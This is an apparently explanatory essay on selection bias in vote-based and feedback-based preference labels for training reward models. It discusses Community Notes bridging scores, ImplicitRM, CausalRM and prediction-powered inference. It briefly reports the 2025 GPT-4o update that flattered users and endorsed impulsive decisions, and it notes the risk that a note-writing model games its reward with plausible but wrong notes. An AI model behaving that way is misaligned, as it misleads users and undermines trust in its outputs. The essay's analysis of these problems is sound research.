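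The model also assumes that the adjustments add up, so that being over 55 shifts a Democrat's preferences as much as a Republican's. The researchers checked this by looking at how often each combination of groups called a tie. For age and politics in the United States, departures from the additive pattern explained only 7 percent of the variation. For politics and ethnicity in Britain, they explained 50 percent and reached 8.5 percentage points, although some of those combinations had very few observations, in one case 26. The check is also rather indirect, because two groups that call ties equally often could still prefer opposite models.

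When a participant's age, ethnicity or politics is unknown, the model sets its adjustment for that trait to zero. Forum votes don't come with any of this information, so every adjustment would be zero, leaving a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties.

### Inferring viewpoints from ratings

A platform may be able to learn something about its raters without asking them. Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, lets users write notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. It finds such notes with a bridging algorithm, which *Birdwatch* (2022) first described when the programme went by that name.

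Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the equation at its core. The algorithm predicts user u's rating of note n as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and i_u is how much more or less generous this user is than the rest. The product f_u · f_n measures how well the note's slant matches the user's viewpoint. The algorithm uses i_n, the approval that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains, as the note's helpfulness score. It places users on a viewpoint scale by fitting the equation to their past ratings, without anyone labeling them as left-wing or right-wing. Two users who keep approving of the same notes therefore end up close together.

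In an idealised case, 80 raters belong to one camp and 20 to another. The first camp has f_u = 1, the second has f_u = −1, everyone is equally generous, and μ is 0.5. Two notes get these results:

| Note | Helpful, camp of 80 | Helpful, camp of 20 | Helpful, all raters | Score i_n |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Partisan note | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0 |
| Broadly accepted note | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.15 |

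The partisan note gets more approval, but the equation attributes its lead to viewpoint (0.5 plus or minus 0.4), which leaves a score of zero. The other note has no slant to explain its 65 percent approval, so it keeps a score of 0.15. If the camps had supplied 20 and 80 raters instead, the partisan note's overall approval would have dropped to 26 percent, but neither score would have changed. This is an advantage over vote totals, which favor whichever camp has more raters.

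But the algorithm ranks notes by agreement across viewpoints, not by the average opinion of a population. If the public is also split 80 to 20 and resembles the raters in each camp, 74 percent of it finds the partisan note helpful. A representative sample would rank that note first, while Community Notes ranks it second. Agreement across viewpoints is a sensible target for notes on contested political claims, since a correction that only one side believes will not persuade the other. It is harder to justify for a baking question. If 74 percent of readers find one explanation of sourdough clearer, there may be no reason to prefer another that has slightly less support overall but appeals more evenly across groups.

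The bridging score also does not remove selection within each camp. If members of the smaller camp are more likely to rate a note when they dislike it, their recorded approval is too low, which lowers the score. The algorithm learns its scale only from people who rate, so the data do not show disagreements between raters and people who never rate.

To use the method on a forum, a developer would need the platform's own records of which user cast which vote across many threads. Even then, the method might work less well than on X, where Community Notes raters can mark a note as not helpful. A forum reader who dislikes an answer often leaves without voting. And if most Reddit users keep to a few subreddits, as the participants in Glenski's usage study did, few voters will have voted in any two given communities, which leaves little data for comparing the communities' scales.

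### Training on agreement across viewpoints

Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose using the ratings to train language models that write notes, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various types of users would rate a draft, and the system would combine the predictions into an expected value of i_n and use that as the reward.

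They expect problems if a model maximises only this reward. Raters' approval doesn't perfectly track accuracy, so the model could learn to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. It could also settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest rewarding some novelty as well, but leave open how to balance the two rewards.

X has since added a feature to the programme called Collaborative Notes, in which a language model drafts a note after an experienced note writer flags a post (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). Human contributors do all the rating and can also suggest changes to the draft. The scoring algorithm runs once a note has at least five ratings.

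A field test shows that bridging scores also depend on exposure. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), about 13 percent of the notes written by a language model reached "helpful" status, compared with 18 percent of those written by people. 1.1 percent of the model's notes ended up as "not helpful", compared with 4.1 percent of the human notes. The paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from these figures because the model submitted its notes later. Like late forum answers, they collected fewer ratings, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings.

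*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses the term "reinforcement learning from community feedback", but its feedback consists of citations, and it doesn't correct for raters' viewpoints. Its preference model learns which of two items the research community received better, which is much closer to a vote-based label than to a bridging score. The paper describes such signals as "inherently capturing community preferences", but citations come only from researchers who found a paper and chose to cite it.

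### Thumbs ratings and a sycophantic chatbot

Chatbot companies can collect feedback from their own users, but most of those users also give none. In a well-known case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, including ones to memory, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company believes user feedback probably made the problem worse, because it "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

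OpenAI doesn't show that selection bias mattered here, because it published no comparison between users who clicked a thumb and users who didn't. Suppose 1,000 people see an agreeable reply and give it 60 thumbs-ups, while 1,000 others see a frank reply and give it 40. This gap could arise without selection bias if 600 people liked the agreeable reply, 400 liked the frank one, and 10 percent of the satisfied users clicked in each case. It could also arise from selection bias if 400 people liked each reply, but flattery raised the share of satisfied users who clicked from 10 to 15 percent.

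Some evidence favours the first explanation. Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users and looked at usage patterns and side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It says these users seemed to like the model but gives no separate results for each measure. Usage patterns, however, include people who never click a thumb. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". If users sincerely enjoy flattery today and regret it a month later, the ratings contain measurement error, and collecting them from every user would not help. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because the user data looked good.

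### Separating preference from action

The two explanations for the 60 thumbs-ups differ in how many people were satisfied and what share of them acted on it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* presents ImplicitRM, a method intended to estimate both from logs of user behaviour. The paper uses copying as its main example, and its summary for the ICML conference also lists upvotes.

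The method starts from a simple equation:

feedback = preference × action.

Each term is 0 or 1. A copy appears in the log only if the user liked the response and also acted on it. Every response therefore belongs to one of four groups, three of which look identical in the log:

| Group | User liked it | User was ready to act | Copy in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
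| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

A developer who treats every uncopied response as disliked mislabels the ones that users liked. ImplicitRM is designed to estimate how many uncopied responses users liked.

It uses two small neural networks, both of which read a language model's numerical summary of the prompt and response. One estimates p, the probability that a user likes the response. The other estimates t, the probability that a user acts. If a response was copied, the method counts it as liked. If not, it calculates the chance that the user liked it anyway:

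P(liked, given no copy) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

Suppose the networks estimate p = 0.6 and t = 0.5 for a certain kind of response. These estimates imply that users will copy 30 out of 100 such responses. Each of the other 70 has a 43 percent chance of being liked, so the method counts about 30 of them as liked and 40 as disliked. It does a similar calculation for action. It then trains both networks towards these counts, recalculates the chances and repeats. When training ends, the developer keeps the first network as the reward model.

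### Two explanations for the same feedback

Now suppose users actually copy 30 of the 100 responses. The estimates p = 0.6 and t = 0.5 match this rate exactly, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The method counts the 30 copied responses and 30 of the uncopied ones as liked. That makes 60 out of 100, which matches its estimate of p, so training leaves the estimates unchanged.

But p = 0.3 and t = 1.0 also give 0.3. Under these estimates, everyone who likes a response copies it, so the chance that a user liked an uncopied response is zero. The method therefore counts 30 out of 100 as liked, which matches its estimate, and training again leaves the estimates unchanged. The same log fits both the first pair of estimates, which implies that most users liked the responses, and the second, which implies that most did not.

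Statisticians call this an identification problem. More than one value of the unknown quantity produces the same data, so collecting more data can't settle which is right. A copying rate of 30 percent is compatible with any value of p from 0.3 to 1. Similarly, the developer with 30 votes for A and 40 for B could get almost any answer by changing the assumed propensity ratio.

The paper proves that its training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of belonging to each group equal the true ones. Anyone who knew the true probabilities would already know how many silent users were satisfied, which is what the method is supposed to estimate. The theorem is correct, but it does not guarantee that training will find the right probabilities.

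The equations don't determine which network measures preference. Swapping the two networks' estimates would leave p × t unchanged, so they would fit the feedback just as well. The paper gives both networks the same structure and input, so the labels "preference" and "action" come from the researchers, not the data. In practice, the networks' starting values and the details of training may lead them to a sensible answer, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

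Assuming that the readiness to copy, t, depends only on the prompt can solve part of the problem. If users copy one answer to a question 30 percent of the time and another 15 percent of the time, they must then like the first twice as often, whatever the value of t. This assumption suits the contrast that motivated the paper, between factual questions and open conversation. But a vote-based label already compares two answers to the same question, so differences between kinds of prompt cancel out without any correction. Forum labels are biased when people who like one answer in a thread are more likely to vote than people who like the other. Correcting that bias requires letting t vary between answers, and then the logs aren't enough to separate t from p.

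A platform could narrow the range with randomised encouragement. Suppose a reminder to copy anything useful raises the copying rate from 30 to 45 percent among the users who get it. If the reminder doesn't change what people like, at least 45 percent of users must like the responses, which rules out p = 0.3 but leaves every value from 0.45 to 1 possible.

### Results on simulated feedback

ImplicitRM tests its method on simulated feedback, not on records of real users copying or voting on responses. It takes three datasets in which every response already has a rating, splits the ratings at the median into liked and not liked, and simulates users who give feedback on only some responses. "Liked" means a high helpfulness rating in HelpSteer and a high score from GPT-4 in UltraFeedback. In PKU-SafeRLHF, it depends on how severe the potential harm is.

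Because the users are simulated, the researchers know the true label of every response, including those that received no feedback, and can check the estimates against it. But whether the result applies to real users depends on whether their reasons for not giving feedback resemble those in the simulation.

The simulation doesn't quite match the model. ImplicitRM assumes that, for a given text, whether a user acts is unrelated to whether they like the response, which is ignorable selection with the text as the measured characteristic. In the simulation, users always act on a response they like and act half the time on one they dislike. Suppose users like 60 percent of one kind of response. They then act 80 percent of the time overall (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5), and 60 percent of the responses receive positive feedback. Even dividing by the true 80 percent would give an estimate of 75 percent liked,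 instead of 60.

The mismatch may do little harm here, because a disliked response produces no copy whether or not the user acts, so only the action rate among satisfied users affects the log. If the second network learns that rate, which is 100 percent in the example, the first can still arrive at 60 percent. But nothing in the log ensures this, because 0.75 × 0.8 and 0.6 × 1.0 fit it equally well.

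A bigger concern is that the researchers hid or revealed positive feedback at random until a chosen share of liked responses had it. This let them control how much feedback was missing, but it also made a liked answer to a factual question as likely to have feedback as a liked reply in open conversation. The test therefore leaves out the difference in feedback rates that motivated the method.

The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each method's estimates explain. The naive method treats all silence as dislike. The middle column shows the best result among the other methods.

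| Dataset | Naive method | Best alternative | ImplicitRM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did best on all three datasets, although some alternatives had a smaller average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. It improved greatly on the naive method but only modestly on the best alternative, so much of the gain comes from recognising that silence isn't always dislike, which the stronger alternatives also do. The advantage over the naive method was greatest when few satisfied users gave feedback. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when 10 percent of liked responses had feedback and 0.10 when 90 percent did.

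Several of the alternatives assume that every liked response is equally likely to go without feedback. The paper attributes their lower scores to selection bias, which violates this assumption, but the random hiding in the simulation appears to satisfy it. ImplicitRM may just be a better way to train a model on this kind of data, which would still be useful. The comparison doesn't show that it can distinguish a popular response from one that merely prompts people to act.

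The researchers also tried the method without training the network that estimates action. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² fell from 0.79 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that readiness to act varies between responses. But an untrained network would also get the average level of action wrong, which alone could lower R².

Finally, they used the reward models to train other language models to refuse harmful requests. With a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the share of safe responses on the HarmBench test was 84 percent with the naive reward model, 91 percent with the best alternative and 93 percent with ImplicitRM. Another language model judged which responses were safe. These results show that better estimates of the hidden labels lead to better training, but they can't show whether the method would find the right labels in a forum, where the process that hides them is unknown.

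### Weighting by the chance of feedback

Some of the same researchers took a different approach slightly earlier. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues observe that users tend to give feedback on responses they feel strongly about. They estimate the probability that a user gives feedback on each response and weight the feedback by the inverse of that probability. If one kind of response gets feedback 20 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time, each piece of feedback counts 5 times for the first and 50 times for the second. This keeps rarely rated responses from having too little influence on the reward model. The method also adjusts for mistaken feedback, such as an accidental click.

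Unlike ImplicitRM, this approach suits data in which people express both approval and disapproval. It can correct for some responses drawing more feedback than others, but not necessarily for differences in who gives feedback on a single response. Suppose 600 readers like an answer and 400 don't, and, as in the earlier two-answer thread, 5 percent of satisfied readers and 10 percent of dissatisfied readers give feedback. The platform records 30 approvals and 40 disapprovals. The probability of feedback on this answer is 7 percent, so every rating gets a weight of about 14, and approval stays at 43 percent. To recover the true 60 percent, the platform would have to give approvals a weight of 20 and disapprovals a weight of 10. It would need the separate feedback rates of satisfied and dissatisfied readers to do that, and it doesn't know them.

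The paper reports that its reward models improved results on two safety tests, by 32.7 percent on HarmBench and 49.2 percent on WildGuardMix. Like ImplicitRM's improvements, these gains show that the weights helped on the researchers' data, but they don't identify the feedback rates in other datasets.

Both methods would be hard to apply to forum data because they need a record of responses that people saw and did not react to. A chatbot company has this record because it knows which reply it showed to each user. A forum's vote totals don't include it, and page views don't show how many people scrolled down to the fourth answer.

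### When users' goals shape the prompts

Even a perfect model of who gives feedback would not correct for users' goals, which affect both the prompts they write and how they judge the answers. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder, and it can bias a reward model even if every user gives feedback.

For example, suppose experienced programmers prefer a terse answer 75 percent of the time and beginners 25 percent of the time, and question length doesn't affect either group's preference. Experienced programmers write 80 percent of the short questions, and beginners write 80 percent of the long ones. In the data, users prefer the terse answer for 65 percent of short questions and 35 percent of long ones. A reward model that sees only the text will learn to score terse answers higher when the question is short.

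That works on average as long as the same people keep asking the questions. But the hospital analyst might ask a short question because she doesn't know the technical terms, and the model will favour the terse answer she probably doesn't want. If more beginners like her start using the chatbot, until they write 80 percent of the short questions, only 35 percent of the people asking short questions will prefer the terse answer, but the model will still predict 65 percent.

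Neither census weights nor feedback probabilities would necessarily fix this. Weighting by age doesn't separate beginners from experts of the same age, and everyone in the example gives feedback. The developer would need to record what users are trying to do, or break the link between goals and prompts by assigning questions to raters at random. Forum voting probably doesn't break that link, even though voters judge answers to other people's questions, because they choose which threads to open. Someone who opens a thread about a crashing script is likely to want much the same thing as the person who asked.

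## Checking votes against a small random sample

To find out what silent readers prefer, a developer can draw pairs of answers at random from the vote dataset and show them to a probability sample of the target population, in which everyone had a known chance of selection. Participants see the two answers in random order, without scores or authors' names, and choose the one they prefer. The developer then compares these choices with the vote-based labels for the same pairs.

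With this design, the developer doesn't need to know the voters' characteristics or make assumptions about people who gave no feedback, because the developer controls both random draws. It costs more than downloading votes, but a few hundred pairs can reveal a large bias.

### Following up people who did not reply

The idea goes back to 1946, when the statisticians Hansen and Hurwitz proposed a way to deal with unanswered mail surveys. A pollster posts questionnaires to a random sample, then sends interviewers to a random selection of the people who did not reply. Sharma and Singh (2014), in *Method of Estimation in the Presence of Non-response and Measurement Errors Simultaneously*, give the estimator as

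estimate = w₁ȳ₁ + w₂ȳ₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of the sample who did and did not reply, ȳ₁ is the average answer in the replies, and ȳ₂ is the average in the follow-up interviews.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 people reply by post, and 70 percent of them prefer A. Interviewers visit 70 of the other 700, and half of those prefer A. The estimated share of all 1,000 who prefer A is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50, or 56 percent. The postal replies alone would have given a figure 14 points too high, which is the share who did not reply (w₂ = 0.7) times the 20-point difference between the two groups.

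Each interview represents ten people, so the estimate is fairly imprecise. Its standard error is 4.3 points, about the same as for a random sample of 135 people who all answered. The estimate from the 300 postal replies has a standard error of only 2.6 points, but it is biased.

A developer can't copy this method exactly, because nobody has a list of the readers who left a thread without voting. But the developer has a complete list of the pairs, and can sample from it and recruit judges elsewhere, for example from a random sample of home addresses.

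### From interviews to prediction-powered inference

Survey researchers call this two-phase sampling. They measure everything in a large first sample with a method that takes little effort, then measure a random part of that sample with one that takes much more. For preference labels, the votes are the first measurement and the panel's judgments are the second.

The simplest way to combine them is the difference estimator, which Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces to a 1976 paper by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. Applied to votes, it is

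estimate = vote average on all pairs + (panel average − vote average on the sampled pairs).

The part in brackets estimates how far the votes are from the panel, and adding it removes that error from the full dataset. This works however the voters selected themselves. If they favour long answers too often, for example, that bias is in both vote averages and cancels.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, brought the formula to machine learning, using a model's predictions as the easily obtained measurement. They note that for an average it is the difference estimator, and they extend the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. In one test, they needed 189 human-labelled images to show that more than 20 percent of galaxies have spiral arms, compared with 449 when they ignored the model's predictions. Treating predictions as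 true labels gave an interval that missed the right answer in every application they tried.

Poor predictions can make the corrected estimate less precise than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = panel average + λ × (vote average on all pairs − vote average on the sampled pairs).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the votes, and setting it to 1 gives the difference estimator. With f for the vote label and y for the panel's judgment, the most precise choice is

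λ = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f)),

where n is the number of sampled pairs and N is the number in the dataset. The better the votes predict the panel's judgments, the larger λ is. This tuned version also has an older counterpart, the generalised regression estimator, as both Mozer and *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) point out.

### An example with 10,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, and the longer answer won the vote in 64 percent of them. The developer draws 500 pairs at random, gives each to 25 people from a panel, and takes their majority choice as the panel's verdict.

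Using one judge per pair would be cheaper but misleading. If 60 percent of people preferred the longer answer in every pair, the majority of a large representative crowd would choose it nearly every time, while single judges would choose it 60 percent of the time. The developer would find a gap of almost 40 points even if there were no selection bias. The majority in a group of 25 judges would choose the longer answer about 85 percent of the time, so even groups of that size are a little small for comparison with threads that have hundreds of votes.

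The 500 verdicts come out as follows:

| | Panel prefers longer | Panel prefers shorter | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Votes favour longer | 44.5% | 19.5% | 64% |
| Votes favour shorter | 10.5% | 25.5% | 36% |
| Total | 55% | 45% | 100% |

The panel chooses the longer answer 55 percent of the time and disagrees with the votes on 30 percent of pairs. The votes favour the longer answer 9 percentage points more often than the panel does, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 14 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap. About 280 pairs would have been enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, but a 3-point gap would take about 2,600 pairs for the same chance.

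The developer can now estimate how often the target population prefers the longer answer in four ways:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of panel verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Votes alone | 64% | 0.5 points | Biased |
| Panel alone | 55% | 2.2 points | 500 |
| Plain correction (λ = 1) | 55% | 2.5 points | about 410 |
| Tuned correction (λ = 0.38) | 55% | 2.1 points | about 585 |

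All three methods that use the panel give 55 percent because the votes favour the longer answer in 64 percent of the sampled pairs, the same share as in the full dataset. In practice, the two shares will differ slightly. If the sample's share were 67 percent, the sample would contain too many threads in which the longer answer won the vote. The plain correction would then lower the panel's 55 percent by the full 3-point difference, and the tuned correction would lower it by 1.2 points.

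The plain correction does worse than the panel alone because the votes disagree with the panel so often that subtracting them adds more noise than it removes. It would help only if disagreement fell below about 24 percent.

The tuned correction helps only slightly. Adding 10,000 vote-based labels provides as much information as 85 extra verdicts, and adding ten million would provide only as much as about 89. The gain depends mainly on R², the share of the variation in the verdicts that the votes explain, which is only 0.15 here. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) gives the effective sample size as n / (1 − R²) when n verdicts are combined with a very large set of labels. If the votes and the panel disagreed on 10 percent of pairs instead of 30, the 500 verdicts combined with the labels would provide as much information as about 1,320 verdicts.

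Wei and Zhu's results suggest that modest gains are normal. They predicted answers to 83 questions from two large American surveys, using census data on people's characteristics. Their models increased the effective sample size for estimating averages by about 7 to 12 percent. Predictions from language models helped less.

A developer who only wants to know how often people prefer longer answers could therefore pay for the 500 verdicts and almost ignore the votes. In this calculation, the votes mainly show what the bias was. They may still be valuable for training a reward model, which has to learn far more than one percentage.

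The 9-point gap includes the effects of self-selection, herding and other influences on votes, and only a blind test that includes the site's regular voters could separate them. The standard errors are slightly too small if one person judges many pairs or several pairs come from the same thread, because those verdicts are not independent.

### Songs and coats chosen at random

Researchers who study recommender systems have used random samples in this way for years. Their problem is similar, because people choose which films to watch and which songs to rate.

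Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, studied LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. In 2006, they asked users to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, then compared these ratings with those the same users had given during normal listening. The random songs received many times fewer four- and five-star ratings.

In about 1,700 cases, a user had rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings agreed well. People were therefore not judging much more harshly in the study, and most of the difference came from which songs they had rated. LaunchCast radio contributed to this by letting users steer it towards songs they liked.

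Users also said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Ninety-four percent said they very often rated songs they loved, and 78 percent said the same of songs they hated, but only 37 percent said so of songs they felt neutral about. This pattern, which also appears in the restaurant reviews, makes selection nonignorable.

Two public datasets contain both self-selected and random ratings, so researchers can train a model on the self-selected ratings and test it on the random ones. According to *TDR-CL* (2022), Yahoo R3 has 311,704 self-selected and 54,000 random ratings of songs. Coat has 6,960 self-selected and 4,640 random ratings of coats from 290 people. On Coat, *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) found a large gap between a model's measured performance on self-selected ratings and on random ones.

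That gap can reverse a comparison between models. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) took a complete table of movie ratings and hid about 95 percent of them, mostly the low ones. They then compared two sets of predictions whose average errors on the full table were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. On the visible ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked much better. When the researchers divided each visible error by the probability that its rating would be visible, they recovered the correct figures almost exactly.

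They could do this because they had hidden the ratings themselves and knew the probabilities. With real ratings, the probabilities can't be worked out from the self-selected ratings alone, but a small random sample makes it possible to estimate them. Suppose people rate a tenth of all songs, and five-star songs make up 5 percent of a random sample but 30 percent of self-selected ratings. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone rates a five-star song is 0.30 × 0.10 / 0.05, or 60 percent. If one-star songs make up 50 percent of the random sample and 20 percent of the self-selected ratings, the chance that someone rates a one-star song is 4 percent. Each self-selected one-star rating should then count 15 times as much as a five-star one.

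Corrections have also worked on real ratings, which is encouraging because nobody knew the true probability that a person would rate a given item. Schnabel and colleagues' weighted method predicted ratings of randomly chosen items in Yahoo R3 and Coat clearly better than the standard method. Marlin and colleagues improved predictions for randomly chosen songs by modelling how people's opinions of a song affected whether they rated it.

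Marlin and colleagues chose the songs at random but not the people, who joined by clicking a link in the radio player. Their study therefore shows only what happens when people choose which items to judge. A label based on forum votes can also be wrong because of which people judge an item, and measuring that requires a random sample of people as well.

SHP, *WorldPM* and LitBench did not test their vote-based labels in this way. GuessTheKarma came close, with independent judges and hidden scores, but its players were volunteers and they compared images. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applied prediction-powered inference to 55,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Its cheap judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with the human choices 68 percent of the time. That is close to the 70 percent agreement in the example, but the study treated the choices of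 Arena's self-selected visitors as the truth, whereas a check on forum votes would treat self-selected choices as the measurement to correct.

### Correcting an average and correcting a reward model

A developer who knows that votes favour longer answers by 9 points too much still does not know which labels are wrong. The bias may also be larger or smaller than 9 points in some parts of the data.

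Suppose half of the 10,000 pairs are about cooking and half are about law, and the longer answer wins 64 percent of the votes in each. The panel also chooses the longer cooking answer 64 percent of the time, but it chooses the longer legal answer only 46 percent of the time. The average gap is still 9 points. If the developer subtracts 9 points from both subjects, the estimate for cooking will be 9 points too low and the estimate for law will still be 9 points too high.

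Mozer shows that collecting more labels does not reduce this kind of error. If a researcher applies one overall correction to two groups whose prediction errors differ, the estimated difference between the groups stays biased. Estimating a separate correction for each group fixes this but requires many more labels. Spread evenly over SHP's 18 subreddits, 500 pairs would give about 28 each, and the panel's figure for each subreddit would have a standard error of roughly 9 points. Matching the original precision in every subreddit would take 9,000 pairs and, with 25 judges per pair, 225,000 judgments.

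A reward model has to do more than that, because it must score answers to prompts that are in no dataset. Angelopoulos and colleagues' methods can correct a very simple one. In place of the usual training loss, the developer would minimise

loss on votes for all pairs + loss on panel verdicts for the sampled pairs − loss on votes for the sampled pairs.

*PPI++* multiplies both vote terms by λ. The method covers logistic regression, which includes the Bradley-Terry model when the score is a weighted sum of a few features. If the only feature were which answer is longer, a model fitted to the votes would give the longer answer a bonus of log(64/36), or 0.58 points. The corrected bonus would be log(55/45), or 0.20. Even here, votes may help less than they do for an average, since Wei and Zhu found smaller gains for regression coefficients.

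The same loss would be risky to use with a large neural network because its last term rewards the model for disagreeing with the votes on the sampled pairs. A model with billions of parameters could memorise the 150 pairs on which the panel and the votes disagreed. It could then reduce the loss without limit by widening the score gap in favour of the panel's choices, while learning nothing about other prompts. A developer could more safely use the sample to correct a few broad tendencies, such as the bonus for length, and hold out some verdicts to test whether the new reward model agrees with the panel more often than the old one.

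The developer would also need to repeat the check, because forum audiences change and so do the questions people bring to a chatbot. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related argument that even a very accurate language model judge can't reproduce every individual's preferences, so reliable rankings still require a continuing supply of human judgments.

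### How far to trust the panel

Every correction in this design moves the labels towards the panel's opinion. If the panel is wrong, the correction is wrong too, and the standard error does not reflect the mistake.

Many people who are randomly invited to join a panel refuse. Wei and Zhu point out that surveys with high response rates have become harder to sustain, and that prediction-powered inference makes an estimate more precise without making the sample representative. The Axios-Ipsos vaccine survey recruited its panel at random and was still off by about 4 points. If a panel could be off by that much in either direction, a measured gap of 9 points between the votes and the panel would mean a true gap of 5 to 13 points, before allowing for chance. That would still indicate bias in the votes, but a measured gap of 3 points could be due to the panel's error alone.

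Panellists may also lack the knowledge to judge an answer. Most adults have never written a script, so most of a random sample of the public would be guessing which fix works. A lay panel could prefer a wrong proof, as Chatbot Arena's visitors once did. For programming questions, the developer could sample people who write at least some code, including occasional users like the hospital analyst, and ask which answer they would rather receive.

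Even a representative and competent panel can give scores that don't reflect real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues studied cases in which the same paid rater scored an identical exchange more than once. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference. They chose the 44 for their inconsistency, so this doesn't mean that most ratings lack a real preference, but it does show that a paid rater will give a score even when there is hardly anything to judge.

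Near-random answers from the panel could create a false gap between its choices and the votes. Suppose the votes favour the longer answer in 64 percent of pairs. If the panel's choices are effectively random on half of the pairs and favour the longer answer 64 percent of the time on the rest, the panel will choose the longer answer in 57 percent of all pairs. A developer would then conclude that the votes were biased by 7 points, even though the voters may have had a real preference. Letting judges answer "no preference" would help, as would showing each judge a few of the same pairs again some weeks later.

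Repeating pairs won't reveal an error that stays the same each time or that all the judges share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many paid raters' choices in the same direction, in which case adding more raters would not average the shift away. They have not yet tested this hypothesis. A developer can easily guard against such a shift by keeping sessions short, showing the pairs in a different random order to each judge, and checking whether choices drift during a session.
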